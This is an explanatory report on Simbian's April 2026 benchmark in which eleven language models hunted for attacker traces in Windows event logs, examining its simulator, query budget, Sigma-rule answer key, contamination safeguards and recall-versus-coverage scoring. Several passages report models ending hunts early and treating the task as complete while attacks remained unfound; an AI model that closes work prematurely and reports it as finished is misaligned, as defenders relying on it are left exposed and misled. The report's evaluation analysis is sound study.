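# Simbian's April 2026 test of eleven AI models at cyber defence

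## The claim, its source and the terms it uses

In April 2026 Simbian, a company in Mountain View, California, that sells AI software to corporate security teams, published the results of a cyber defence test. It had given eleven leading large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) the records that computers kept during attacks, and told the models to find the attackers' traces. No model reached Simbian's pass mark. *AI Still Struggles To Defend Against Cyberattacks Despite Advancements*, an Indian press report by NewsMobile, quotes Simbian's co-founder and chief executive, Ambuj Kumar, as saying, "None of them came even close to doing a good job on cyber defence." He added that the same models were "better than most humans" at attacking.

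If both statements are true, attackers currently get more out of AI than defenders do. Whether they are true depends a good deal on what Kumar meant by "defence", "passing" and "attacking", and on how much help a model may have and still count as working alone.

### How the claim came about

On 7 April, three weeks before Simbian's announcement, the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says AI models can now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to launch partners such as Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could find and fix the flaws in their own systems first. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues,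 2026) names the model's ability to write exploits (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) as a main reason for the caution. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* also reports a step up on earlier models. India's finance minister met bank leaders to discuss the threat, as Yadav reported on 26 April in *Digital defence in the age of Mythos*, which may help to explain the Indian press's interest in a Californian company's test.

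*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) described the test and summarised results for five models. The paper was posted on 21 April and revised on each of the next two days. Simbian announced the test to the press on 28 April, now with eleven models, and Security Today published *AI Models Struggle to Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) the same day. By 30 April, Vision IAS had covered the test in *Why AI still struggles to defend against cyberattacks* (2026), part of a digest of newspaper articles for people preparing for India's civil service exams. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came top in both the paper and the announcement, but found fewer than one in twenty of the malicious events.

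Simbian wrote in its headline that leading models "alone" do a poor job at "attack discovery". Two days later, Vision IAS wrote in a summary that no model had "successfully defended against all threats", which is a much broader claim. The models in the test searched recordings of attacks that were already over, so they could not have blocked anything.

Simbian's benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) contains no attacking task, so it measured only the defensive side of Kumar's comparison. Interviewed that week for MSSP Alert's *AI Models Can Attack, But Can They Defend?*, Kumar credited the comparison with people to Anthropic, which had "said Mythos does better than most humans on cyberattacks". But Anthropic was writing about finding and exploiting flaws in software, and a cyberattack usually involves other work too, such as moving between machines undetected. Anthropic's evidence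 also came from Mythos Preview, whereas the tested models that MSSP Alert lists include Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not Mythos Preview. Kumar's phrase "the same models" is therefore imprecise. He may well be right that Opus 4.6 or GPT-5 attacks better than most people do, but that claim needs evidence from tests of those models.

Kumar also offered an explanation in Simbian's announcement. "Defense is fundamentally harder than offense," he said, because an attacker works against a known target while a defender has to reason from noisy and partial evidence. For example, he told MSSP Alert that a model that can find a vulnerability in an application may get confused when it has to detect someone else exploiting it. He also predicted that models would remain better at attack than at defence, which goes well beyond what one round of testing on the models of spring 2026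 could establish.

### The terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from the work of a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. Large companies often run their own, and smaller ones tend to hire a provider. To see what the other terms mean, suppose an employee has opened a malicious attachment, and the attacker who sent it can now run programs on the employee's Windows computer. The attacker next wants passwords. Windows keeps login secrets in the memory of a system program called LSASS, and a well-known hacking tool, Mimikatz, can read them.

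Mimikatz leaves traces when it does this because Windows keeps an event log, a time-stamped record of activity on the computer, such as programs starting and users logging in. Many organisations add Sysmon, a free Microsoft tool that records more detail, including which program opened another program's memory. The theft might produce a handful of entries among tens of thousands of others, nearly all from innocent activity such as browser updates and staff logins.

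Defenders describe attacks using ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A MITRE tactic is one of the attacker's aims, such as stealing credentials. The catalogue lists techniques under each tactic, which are general ways of achieving that aim, such as reading passwords out of LSASS. An attack procedure is one recorded way of carrying out a technique, using particular tools and commands on a particular kind of machine. Simbian built its test from 106 attack procedures and scored the models on each tactic separately.

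A Sigma rule is a published pattern that marks log events as suspicious. For the password theft, a rule might mark every event in which a program outside a short list of trusted ones opens the memory of LSASS. Security staff write these rules in a common format and share them, and software then translates each rule into the query language of whatever log system an organisation happens to use. A match is a reason to look and no more than that, since antivirus programs and administrators' tools sometimes do the same things as attackers. (This matters for the scoring: Chona and colleagues derived their answer key, the list of events that count as malicious, from Sigma rules.)

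An agent is a model that works in steps, using tools and reading the results before choosing the next step. Williams (2026), in *Simbian cyber defence benchmark finds all 11 AI models fail*, describes the simple version Simbian used, a "ReAct" loop, in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In Simbian's test, the action was a database query. A model might query every program that started between two and three in the morning, find an odd name in the results, and then query what else that program did. Companies that sell agents usually add much more software around the model to supply context, tools, procedure and checks. This software is called the harness, and it is roughly what Simbian sells.

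### What Simbian sells

Simbian sells three agents. One investigates alerts for a SOC. Another, launched in February 2026, does penetration testing, which means attacking a customer's own web applications to find weak points before a criminal does. The third hunts for attackers in logs, the same work as in the benchmark. Simbian introduced the hunting agent in September 2025 to invited customers only. It was still limited to them when Simbian presented its combined platform in March 2026, five weeks before the benchmark, while the other two agents were on general sale. All three draw on what the company calls its Context Lake, a store of knowledge about each customer's systems, its past decisions and what its experienced staff pass on by word of mouth.

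Simbian has a commercial interest in showing that models fail on their own and succeed inside the right harness. A company that could get a good hunt by running a model straight from Anthropic or OpenAI on its logs would have less reason to pay Simbian. Simbian drew this conclusion about harnesses in its announcement, where Kumar said that models need "a sophisticated harness" and that Simbian had reached 95% accuracy in customers' live systems. Simbian gave no method for that figure. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* drew the same conclusion from the results, and advised security chiefs to ask vendors what forces their product to keep investigating, as well as which model it uses.

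In an earlier benchmark, in June 2025, Simbian tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on investigating alerts inside its own SOC agent. Every model completed between 61% and 67% of the tasks, and Simbian concluded that language models were more capable at this work than people commonly believed. Models did respectably in that test, which used Simbian's product, and badly in the April 2026 test, which didn't. Both results are good for Simbian's sales. The difference between them doesn't measure what the harness adds, because the two tests used different tasks and different models.

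Kumar's remarks have shifted in a similar way. In March 2026, presenting the platform, he said that defenders have "a unique advantage" in knowing their own data and environment. In April he said that defence is fundamentally harder. The two statements can be reconciled, because the advantage lies in knowledge about a particular organisation, which a model fresh from its developer lacks. But that explanation also describes Simbian's product. Kumar already held the underlying view before the benchmark. In an earlier interview, Pulse 2.0's *Simbian*, he called the unreliability of language models an "existential threat" to his plan to automate security with them, and presented Simbian's technology as the way around it. He had previously worked in hardware, as a lead engineer at Nvidia, and at a security start-up that raised $135 million.

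Simbian's commercial interest doesn't make the results wrong. The company described its method in a paper, took its attack recordings from an existing collection, and scored the models against a fixed answer key, which makes it hard to adjust a model's score afterwards. Its interest could more easily have affected the design of the test. Simbian chose which defensive job to test, how much software to put around the models and where to set the pass mark, and a company with a different product might have made all three choices differently.

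### The jobs that "cyber defence" covers

People who defend computer systems do several kinds of work, and a model can be good at one and hopeless at another.

- Fixing flaws: the maintainers of the operating system OpenBSD patch a 27-year-old bug that, by Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview had found.
- Writing detection rules: an analyst reads a report on a new attack and drafts a rule that would catch it, work that *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes language models doing as well.
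- Sorting alerts: of 500 alarms that went off overnight, an analyst dismisses 490 as harmless and passes ten on.
- Guided investigation: an alert says that a laptop in the accounts department ran an unknown program at 2.14 a.m., and an analyst works out where the program came from and what it touched.
- Threat hunting: no alarm has gone off, and an analyst searches last month's event logs for signs that somebody has been stealing passwords anyway.
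- Response and repair: an analyst cuts the laptop off from the network, resets the stolen passwords and restores the damaged files.

Simbian tested threat hunting. This choice greatly affects the test's difficulty, because different defence jobs start with different information. Someone fixing a flaw has the code and can usually run it to check the fix. Someone following up an alert knows which machine and time to examine and what to suspect. A threat hunter has the logs, but does not know how many malicious events they contain, if any, and gets no signal after finding the last one.

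Chona and colleagues call threat hunting the core task of a SOC analyst, which would make failing at it close to failing at the whole job. Ten months earlier, Simbian had described investigating alerts as the primary role of a SOC, which is closer to how most of these teams spend their day. Hunting matters because it is how experienced analysts look for attacks that set off no alarm, but many SOCs do little of it. A model that cannot hunt could still save those teams a lot of work.

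The term "threat hunting" covers tasks of varying scope. *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting* (2025) uses it for a series of 30 tasks, from working out who is behind a threat to responding to the incident, and guides the model through them in order. Chona and colleagues use it much more narrowly, to mean finding the exact times of malicious events in raw logs without guiding questions. Simbian's commercial hunting agent falls somewhere between the two. Simbian explained at its launch that a human hunter first tells the agent which techniques the attackers may be using and roughly where in the organisation they are operating, and the agent then looks for evidence to support this theory. The models in the benchmark were given a short briefing about the threat but were not told where to look.

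## What the test asked the models to do

Simbian gave each model a database of Windows log records, a short briefing about the threat and up to 50 queries to find the attacker. The model answered by submitting the timestamps of the events it judged malicious. A low score can result from a weak model, too strict a query limit or errors in the list of correct answers.

### The recordings and the simulator

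The attacks came from Security-Datasets, a free online collection published by the Open Threat Research Forge (OTRF), a community of security researchers. Contributors carry out a known attack technique on lab machines, record what the machines log, and share the recording. Chona and colleagues took 106 attack procedures from the collection, covering 12 MITRE tactics and 86 sub-techniques (the finest divisions of MITRE's catalogue). They call the procedures "real", which is fair in that people did run the tools on Windows computers. But these were demonstrations, and lab machines lack the everyday activity of an office, such as staff opening spreadsheets.

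One recording typically shows one attack. To get something closer to a break-in, Chona and colleagues wrote a simulator that joins several recordings into a campaign, as if one intruder were working through one organisation. They tested the models on 26 campaigns, which together used 105 of the 106 procedures, or about four attacks per campaign if no procedure appears twice. The simulator shifts the times in the recordings and disguises names, such as those of users and computers. The same settings always produce the same campaign, so Simbian could give every model identical logs. Black Hat MEA reports more than 880 runs across all eleven models, or roughly three attempts per model at each campaign.

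Separate recordings that are joined together lack the connections between events found in a real intrusion. There, a password stolen from a laptop on Monday may open a server on Tuesday, and analysts find the second event by following the first. Consistent renaming could make the same user appear in both recordings, but it couldn't make the first attack lead to the second. A model that follows leads as a good analyst would may therefore run out of them after one attack and have to start again for the next.

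Each campaign filled a database with between 75,000 and 135,000 records. A large company's computers produce far more than this every hour. The records were better evidence than many organisations would have had. According to Black Hat MEA, they included both Windows' own Security log and Sysmon's more detailed one. Without Sysmon, investigators may know that PowerShell, Windows' scripting tool, ran on a machine but not what it connected to, or that a system setting changed but not which program changed it (Perez, 2026, *Building a Detection Foundation*).

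### The loop and the query budget

Simbian instructed the models to find both the attackers and their tactics, MSSP Alert reported. In the ReAct loop, each model wrote a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases, and the software added the results to the conversation. The model could then write another query or submit timestamps. The loop continued until the model signalled that it was finished or ran out of queries.

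This simple loop has no step that checks whether the model has looked for every tactic, or that sends it back to work if it stops early. Black Hat MEA, citing Simbian's own page, reports that some models stopped making progress with queries left because they treated the task as complete. A higher query limit would have made no difference, at least in those runs.

Fifty queries is more than some other tests allow. *CT0* (2026) includes a test on security logs held in a similar database, in which an agent gets six queries to answer one question about an incident. The agent that *HunterAgent* (2026) uses for comparison, also a ReAct agent, may take at most 15 steps. The models in Simbian's test had more to do, though, because they had to find every malicious event in several attacks.

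How much a model can see in 50 queries depends on how many rows each query may return. *CT0* sets the limit at 50 rows and 18,000 characters. Neither the abstract of Chona and colleagues' paper nor Simbian's announcement gives a figure. If Simbian had used the same 50-row limit, a model could have seen at most 2,500 rows in a whole hunt, or 2% to 3% of the database. It would have had to rely on queries that count and group records, with little room for browsing. A tight limit would also cap the score in campaigns with many malicious events, because a model can only submit an exact timestamp that it has seen or can work out.

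A loose limit lets large results fill the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, which makes the model more likely to lose track of what it found earlier. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) also ran models in a ReAct loop on security logs, but their software condensed the conversation whenever it reached 90% of the window.

Chona and colleagues built the benchmark as an environment for Gymnasium, standard software for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying things and receiving rewards. A developer could therefore use the benchmark to train a model as well as to test one. Simbian seems to have planned for this, since it wrote in its announcement that creating an advanced benchmark is often considered the first step towards models that can solve the task.

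### A short hunt, as an illustration

The hunt below, including its names and numbers, is invented but follows the rules of the test. The briefing warns of a group that gets in through email attachments and then steals passwords. *LLMCloudHunter* (2024), a paper on automatically writing detection rules, describes forming and testing hypotheses about the attacker as one of the main principles of threat hunting. So the model starts by hypothesising that if the group has stolen passwords, some program has probably opened the memory of LSASS.

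Its first query counts the records of each type. Windows and Sysmon number their event types, and the model sees that the database contains 6,200 Sysmon events of type 10, which means that one program opened another program's memory. The second query asks which programs did this to LSASS, and how often:

```sql
SELECT SourceImage, COUNT(*)
FROM logs
WHERE EventID = 10 AND TargetImage LIKE '%lsass.exe'
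GROUP BY SourceImage;
```

Eight of the result's nine rows are for parts of Windows or the antivirus program, and each has hundreds of events. The ninth is for upd.exe, a program in a folder that any user can write to, and has three events.

The model retrieves those three events in full, and their timestamps are all within two seconds of 2.14 a.m. Its fourth query, for the start of upd.exe, shows that PowerShell launched it at 2.13 a.m. A fifth shows that Microsoft Word had launched PowerShell a few seconds before, which fits the malicious attachment in the briefing. There is little legitimate reason for Word to start a scripting tool, and even less for an unknown program to read LSASS. The model flags the three memory events and the two program launches by submitting their five timestamps.

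Suppose a model finds five records showing that upd.exe stole passwords from a particular laptop at 2.14 a.m. An experienced analyst would be happy with this, because a colleague could act on it without a list of every record of the theft. But Simbian's test gives credit for each record. If the answer key lists 80 malicious events for the campaign, the model's recall is 5 out of 80, or about 6%. Of the 75 events it missed, 15 came from the same theft, such as the individual script commands that PowerShell logged, and 60 came from three attacks the model hasn't looked for. A model that explains an attack correctly and moves on therefore scores much less than one that also collects every trace.

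The model in this example also never receives feedback on whether it was right. The scoring only partly resembles that of a capture-the-flag contest (CTF), the style Chona and colleagues say it follows. In a CTF, as Yan explains in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals*, the flag is a secret string inside deliberately vulnerable software, and the only way to get it is through a working exploit, so anyone who has the string knows they have succeeded. In Simbian's test, every timestamp is visible in the database, so picking one proves nothing until the scorer compares it with the answer key.

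### What happens to wrong flags

A model could try to make up for this uncertainty by flagging anything remotely suspicious. Simbian defines its pass mark by recall, which wrong flags do not lower, so a program that submitted every timestamp in the database would have a recall of 100%. Neither the paper's abstract nor the announcement mentions a penalty for false alarms or a limit on the number of flags.

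By contrast, Kassianik and colleagues kept the official scoring of Boss of the SOC, a public investigation exercise from the software company Splunk. A wrong answer triggers a hint, which lowers the score. This penalises wrong guesses, just as wrong guesses create work in a real SOC, where somebody has to look into each false alarm.

If Simbian's test did not penalise wrong flags, the models did badly despite lenient scoring. A model would have struggled to flag everything, since writing out 100,000 timestamps would take an enormous amount of text, but it could have submitted a few thousand likely ones. A model that didn't know the scoring rules had no reason to try this and had good professional reasons to avoid it.

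### The answer key

Simbian also had to decide which of the roughly 100,000 records in each campaign were malicious. The recordings come with a description of the attack, but that isn't enough to identify the malicious records, which are mixed with records of normal Windows activity from the same seconds. Chona and colleagues used Sigma rules, broadly counting an event as malicious if a rule matched it. The rules usually carry tags for the relevant parts of MITRE's catalogue too, so it is easy to sort the answers by tactic.

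This method is practical for covering 26 large campaigns, and people outside Simbian wrote and reviewed the rules. It also makes the scoring repeatable, since the same flags always get the same score. Richard Stiennon, an industry analyst whom Simbian quoted in its announcement, praised the benchmark for "deterministic scoring against ground truth". The scoring may well be deterministic, but the answer key is only as accurate as the rules, which are sometimes wrong.

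Suppose the attacker uses a stolen password to log in to a file server at ten in the morning. Windows records the login, but no rule matches the record because hundreds of employees' logins look the same. A model that connected this login with the earlier theft would have done excellent hunting, but it would get no credit because the login isn't among the test's answers. Its recall would be the same as if it had missed the login. That is a serious gap in a test of hunting for attacks that set off no alarm.

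The opposite error arises when a rule flags an antivirus program that opened LSASS for a legitimate reason. If that event is in the answer key, a model that correctly ignores it loses recall. Simbian could have avoided most such errors by checking matches by hand, or by using only the rules that fit the attack in each recording. This error can't explain the low scores, though. Even if half the events in the answer key were harmless, a model that found all the malicious ones would have scored 50%, and the best model scored less than 5%. Harmless matches would matter much more for a future model close to the pass mark.

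A simple program with no AI in it could translate the Sigma rules into SQL, run them on the database and submit the timestamp of every match. The second query in the illustrative hunt is already close to being such a rule. If the program had the same rules as Simbian, and the simulator's disguises left the relevant text intact, it would find nearly every answer within minutes and pass the test, which all eleven models failed.

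The program would be a poor defender in practice, because it would miss the login to the file server and raise many false alarms on a busy corporate network. But its success on the test would show that, in an organisation running the same rules, almost everything the models had to find would already have set off an alert. Simbian measured whether a model could find those events without access to the rules, which is a narrower skill than finding an attacker who has set off no alerts.

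One might still expect leading models to have this skill. Thousands of Sigma rules are public, so the models have probably read many of them in training. A single SQL query can search for dozens of patterns at once, so a model could have used 50 queries to search for many of the patterns it remembered and flagged whatever matched.

The rules may also fit these recordings unusually well. When Microsoft released recordings of attacks in its own lab, it listed developing and validating detection rules faster as one intended use. People presumably use OTRF's recordings in the same way. If some people who write Sigma rules tested them on the recordings that Simbian later used, the rules will catch a larger share of those attacks than of new ones. This would make Simbian's answer key more complete, but it would also overstate how well the plain program detects new attacks.

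Other tests establish the correct answers differently. *LEGION* (2026) tests investigation on simulated company logs. Its simulator attaches a hidden label to each attack event it injects, and removes the label before the records enter the database. The answers therefore don't depend on any detection rule, and the login to the file server would count. The drawback is that the events are simulated, whereas Simbian's came from real machines. *CTI-REALM*, by Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, reverses Simbian's arrangement by having agents write detection rules, which the researchers then check against known facts about attacks they have emulated.

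Human analysts could also relabel a few hundred of Simbian's records, which would give a fair idea of how often the Sigma rules are wrong. *HunterAgent* used a similar check so that its system would not be judged by its own standards. Two security analysts with at least three years' experience each relabelled a sample of results without knowing which system had produced them, and a senior analyst settled their disagreements.

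### Safeguards against memorised answers

OTRF's recordings were public long before the test, so the models may have been trained on them or on articles that analyse them. Test designers call this contamination, and it can raise scores considerably. Kassianik and colleagues checked for it in Boss of the SOC by asking models the questions without giving them any tools, so they couldn't look at the logs. Some models still answered a substantial share of the questions correctly, apparently from memory.

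Simbian's disguises work well against this kind of recall. The answers to Boss of the SOC have been the same since 2017, whereas the answers in Simbian's test are timestamps that the simulator has changed. A model that remembered when a password theft took place in the original recording would gain nothing by submitting that time. Searching for a remembered user or computer name wouldn't work either, if the simulator had replaced it.

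However, the disguises can't stop a model from recognising an attack. The attacker's tools and commands have to stay more or less the same, or there would be nothing left to find. Sigma rules match on these details. A model that had read a detailed analysis of one of the recordings might recognise a distinctive command, recall what the attacker did next and search for that. Stiennon's statement that the benchmark "mutates context to prevent memorization" is therefore too strong. Changing the context makes memorised material less useful, but measuring how much less would take an experiment, such as comparing scores on old recordings with scores on new ones of the same techniques.

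Other tests have stricter safeguards against models having already seen the test material. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Zhang, 2026) reports that experts spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs from scratch for a test of reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), so that no model could have seen them. Yan describes a less laborious method from a test of attacks on smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency). Its designers made a separate subset of contracts that criminals had exploited only after the models' training data ended. Simbian could do something similar by recording new attacks in its own lab.

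Contamination is a minor worry for the April 2026 results, because memorised material would have helped the models and they still did badly. It will matter more if a later model does well, because someone will then have to show that the model's score came from hunting rather than from memorised material.

The recordings and the Sigma rules are public, but reproducing the test also requires the simulator and its settings. In the notes to the paper's second version, dated 22 April, Chona and colleagues offered the complete benchmark and the traces of the models' hunts on request. Not publishing them online helps keep the finished campaigns and their answers out of future training data, but anyone who wants to check the answer key record by record has to ask Simbian for it.

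## What counted as failing, and how the eleven models scored

Simbian reported that the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 46% of the attack evidence by one measure and 4.49% by another. Much of the confusion about the test comes from mixing up these two figures.

### Recall, coverage and the pass mark

Recall, as in the illustrative hunt, is the share of all malicious events that a model correctly flags. Opus 4.6's recall averaged 4.49% over its runs.

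In its announcement, Simbian described the 46% coverage score as an average of "attack evidence per MITRE tactic". This probably means Simbian calculated the model's recall on each tactic, such as stealing credentials, then averaged the results. If so, a tactic with ten malicious events would count as much as one with a thousand.

The pass mark doesn't use an average at all. A model passes only if its recall is at least 50% on every tactic, which Chona and colleagues call the minimum for "unsupervised SOC deployment", meaning a model that hunts with nobody checking its work. Suppose there are T tactics, and that tactic t has N(t) malicious events, of which the model flags F(t). Then:

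- Overall recall = the sum of all F(t), divided by the sum of all N(t)
- Coverage score = the sum of all F(t)/N(t), divided by T
- Pass = F(t)/N(t) is at least 0.5 for every t

A model fails if it does poorly on even one tactic. A model with perfect recall on twelve tactics and 40% on a thirteenth would have a coverage score of 95% and still fail.

### Scores and costs

The eleven models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. MSSP Alert names six: Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek 3.2. Moonshot's entry was presumably Kimi K2.5, which Chona and colleagues had tested for the paper. The other four include at least one each from Alibaba and MiniMax.

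Black Hat MEA gives scores and costs for three of the models, and Security Today gives an approximate detection rate for a fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Coverage score | Malicious events flagged | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.46 | 4.49% | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 0.17 | 2.24% | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | about 2% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | – | 1.44% | $0.19 |

The other seven models, including Anthropic's newer Opus 4.7, all did worse than Opus 4.6.

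Opus 4.6 flagged about three times as many malicious events as Gemini 3 Flash and cost about 95 times as much. It flagged twice as many as GPT-5 and cost 17 times as much. A SOC that ran one such hunt every hour would pay about $157,500 a year for Opus 4.6 and about $1,700 for Gemini 3 Flash. The larger sum is comparable to what it costs to employ an experienced analyst in the United States, and many companies would pay that much for a model that could hunt threats effectively.

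The developers' prices probably explain only part of the gap in cost. In a ReAct loop, the model reprocesses the whole conversation at every step, including the results of earlier queries. If each query adds the same amount of text, a hunt of 50 queries makes the model process 1 + 2 + ... + 50 = 1,275 units of text, while a hunt of ten queries makes it process 55. The longer hunt uses five times as many queries but costs about 23 times as much, before any discount for repeated text. GPT-5 was one of the models that often stopped early, so its $1.07 may partly reflect short hunts.

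### How 46% and 4.5% can both be true

A model can score ten times higher on coverage than on recall if most of the malicious events belong to a tactic on which it does badly. The example below uses invented numbers of events and assigns each event to only one tactic, but its percentages are close to those reported for Opus 4.6. Security Today reports that Opus 4.6 did best on a tactic called Resource Development, at 63%, and scored 25% on Collection. According to the paper's abstract, the model reached 50% on five of 13 tactics.

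| Tactics | Malicious events in each | Flagged in each | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tactics | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Six tactics | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| Collection | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| One very large tactic | 2,400 | 0 | 0% |

The model flagged 119 of the 2,640 events (60 + 54 + 5), so its recall is 4.5%. Its coverage score is the average of its percentages for the 13 tactics. Five are 60%, six are 45%, one is 25% and one is zero, so the average is 46%. The model passes on five tactics and fails on eight.

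Windows logs can produce such a lopsided distribution because some attack tools trigger thousands of nearly identical records in one burst, for instance by reading one system setting after another. If a Sigma rule matches every record in the burst, one attack can supply most of the answer key.

Still, the reported figures fit this explanation only if the events were this lopsided. Overall recall is a weighted average of the recalls on each tactic, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. If Collection, at 25%, had been Opus 4.6's worst tactic, the model's overall recall would have been at least 25%. The model must have done much worse on some other tactic that held most of the events. Simbian's statement that every model "effectively missed entire attack categories" supports this.

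But Opus 4.6 can't have missed many categories. For 13 tactics to average 46%, their percentages must add up to about 598. The five that it passed contribute at most 5 × 63 = 315, and Collection adds 25. The remaining seven have to supply the other 258, with each of them below 50, so at least six of the seven must be above zero. On these figures, Opus 4.6 drew a complete blank on one tactic at most. (The calculation combines the paper's five passes with percentages from the later announcement, so it would fail if the number of passes had changed in between.)

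Another possibility is that the coverage score doesn't count events. "Attack evidence" might mean, for example, that Simbian credited the model with a whole attack technique once it had flagged any one of that technique's events. Then 46% would mean that Opus 4.6 had flagged at least one event from nearly half the techniques, a much better result than 4.49% suggests. The paper's abstract suggests that the score does count events, because it defines the pass mark by recall and reports that the leader met it on five tactics. It is also possible that some malicious events belonged to no scored tactic because the Sigma rules that matched them had no tactic tag. Missing those events would lower overall recall without affecting coverage.

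To pass, Opus 4.6 needed to reach 50% on eight more tactics and to double its recall on Collection. Raising its average by four points would not have been enough. Readers of the press coverage could easily conclude that it nearly passed, because MSSP Alert reported that the model averaged "46% success" and, in the next sentence, that "a score of 50% was needed to pass". Both numbers are correct, but they measure different things.

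The best model flagged 4.49% of the malicious events, not nearly half. Kumar gave this figure in the same MSSP Alert article, which doesn't explain how it relates to the 46%.

### Differences between the paper and the announcement

The 22 April version of the paper's abstract covers five models: Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. It lists Opus 4.6's average recall as 3.8%. Six days later, Simbian announced results for eleven models, with Opus 4.6's recall at 4.49%.

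Adding six models can't have changed Opus 4.6's score. Simbian may have run Opus 4.6 more times, corrected the answer key or averaged the results differently. The attacks seem to have stayed the same, since both sets of results cover 105 attack procedures. The change of 0.7 percentage points doesn't affect the verdict, but it suggests that small gaps between models in this test may mean little. For example, the gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro's "about 2%" and GPT-5's 2.24% is smaller than the change in Opus 4.6's score.

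The abstract also describes the attack procedures as spanning 12 tactics, but reports that Opus 4.6 passed on "5 of 13 tactics". A likely explanation is that the two totals come from different labels. The people who recorded the attacks labelled each one with the tactic it demonstrates, while the answer key comes from Sigma rules, which have their own tags. Those tags may include a tactic that none of the recordings was meant to show.

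Resource Development is a good candidate. It is MITRE's name for an attacker's preparations, such as renting servers or obtaining hacking tools. Most of this happens before the break-in and outside the victim's network, so a lab recording of Windows computers probably wasn't meant to demonstrate it. But some Sigma rules carry the Resource Development tag because they detect well-known tools that the attacker must have obtained beforehand. If these events came from such rules, that would also help explain why Opus 4.6 did best on this tactic, since the name of a famous hacking tool is one of the easier things to spot in a log. Collection, where it did poorly, covers gathering the data to be stolen, for example by copying files into one folder, which employees also do.

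The abstract's statement that the leader met the mark on five tactics and "the remaining four on zero" is also easy to misread. The four are the other models, none of which reached 50% on any tactic.

### Why the models fell short

The clearest reported failure is that some models ended the hunt early. Security Today reports that GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which levelled off at around 2%, often did so. Black Hat MEA calls this "lethal" in a real incident, because an agent that confidently closes a hunt may leave the attacker free to carry on and is harder to challenge than a tired human analyst.

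Stopping early is an understandable mistake in this test. A model that has traced a stolen password back to an email attachment has a complete account of one attack, and nothing in the logs indicates that the campaign contains three more, unrelated attacks. A good analyst would keep looking anyway, because one intrusion often leads to others, and would probably check for each of MITRE's tactics before closing the case.

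Even a model that keeps going can miss an event. Its queries may never return the event, or the model may classify it as normal activity, or identify it as malicious but not submit the timestamp.

That last failure could explain a lot of missing recall, because the test gives credit for each record and analysts normally cite only a few. If a hacking tool has left 2,400 nearly identical entries, a model that cited two or three of them would have a recall of about 0.1% on that tactic, almost the same score as a model that had missed the attack. Some of the models that Simbian says missed entire categories may therefore have found the attack but flagged very few of its records.

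The way models search makes this more likely. A query that counts events by program shows the model that something is wrong but gives no timestamps, so the model needs another query to get them. To pass on a tactic with 2,400 events, it would need to submit 1,200 timestamps. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and a precise timestamp takes roughly 20 of them, so writing out 1,200 timestamps would take about 24,000 tokens. *APTInvestBench* (2026), a test of how well models investigate skilled and patient intruders, allows a model 50,000 tokens of output for an entire investigation. The task would have been much easier for the models Simbian tested if they could have submitted query results directly.

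Simbian could find out how often the models failed to find malicious events and how often they found them but didn't report them. The records of the hunts show which rows each query returned, so a simple program could compare the malicious events each model saw with those it flagged. Suppose Opus 4.6 saw 40% of the malicious events and flagged a tenth of those. Its searching would be fairly good and its reporting poor. If it saw only 5%, the problem would be its searching. Simbian could also tell the models to submit every matching record, including near-duplicates, and see how far recall rises. The distinction matters for improving the models because a change in the instructions might fix poor reporting but would do little for poor searching.

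### Whether the pass mark suits real work

The case for a strict pass mark depends on the word "unsupervised", which means nobody would catch what a model misses. A model that is excellent on average but unable to detect one tactic would leave a permanent gap in an organisation's defences, and its average score would hide that gap. Chona and colleagues therefore have a good reason to look at each tactic separately. They also allow a model to miss half of the events in each tactic, which sounds generous.

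In practice, though, defenders rarely need to find half of the events, because a single good lead can expose an intruder. Once an analyst knows that upd.exe read the passwords on one laptop, they can disconnect the laptop, search every other computer for the same file and check where the stolen passwords have been used. An intruder also has to use several tactics to reach their goal, so a hunter who is bad at spotting Collection may still catch the same person stealing credentials a day earlier.

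Recall can even rank models in the wrong order. In a campaign with four attacks and 100 malicious events, one model might flag 30 events, all from the same attack, for a recall of 30%. Another might flag one event from each attack, for a recall of 4%. Most SOCs would prefer the second model, provided that it didn't also raise hundreds of false alarms, because its leads would let analysts discover all four attacks.

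The pass mark is also too lenient in one respect. Suppose a tactic includes two attacks, one with 90 events and the other with ten. A model that finds every event from the larger attack but misses the smaller one completely has 90% recall on the tactic and passes easily. This scoring gives the least weight to attacks that leave few traces, which are the ones threat hunting exists to find.

A more useful figure would be the share of attacks for which a model flagged at least one event, reported with its number of false alarms. Simbian could calculate both from its existing runs. Opus 4.6, with a recall of 4.49%, might have found a lead to one attack in each campaign or to all four, and a SOC would value those results very differently.

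Completeness matters more after the first lead. To remove an intruder for good, the SOC has to find every computer and account the intruder took over, because the intruder can return through any that the SOC misses. The SOC doesn't need every log record about them, though. An analyst who has identified a compromised laptop from three log records gains little from the next 300 about the same laptop.

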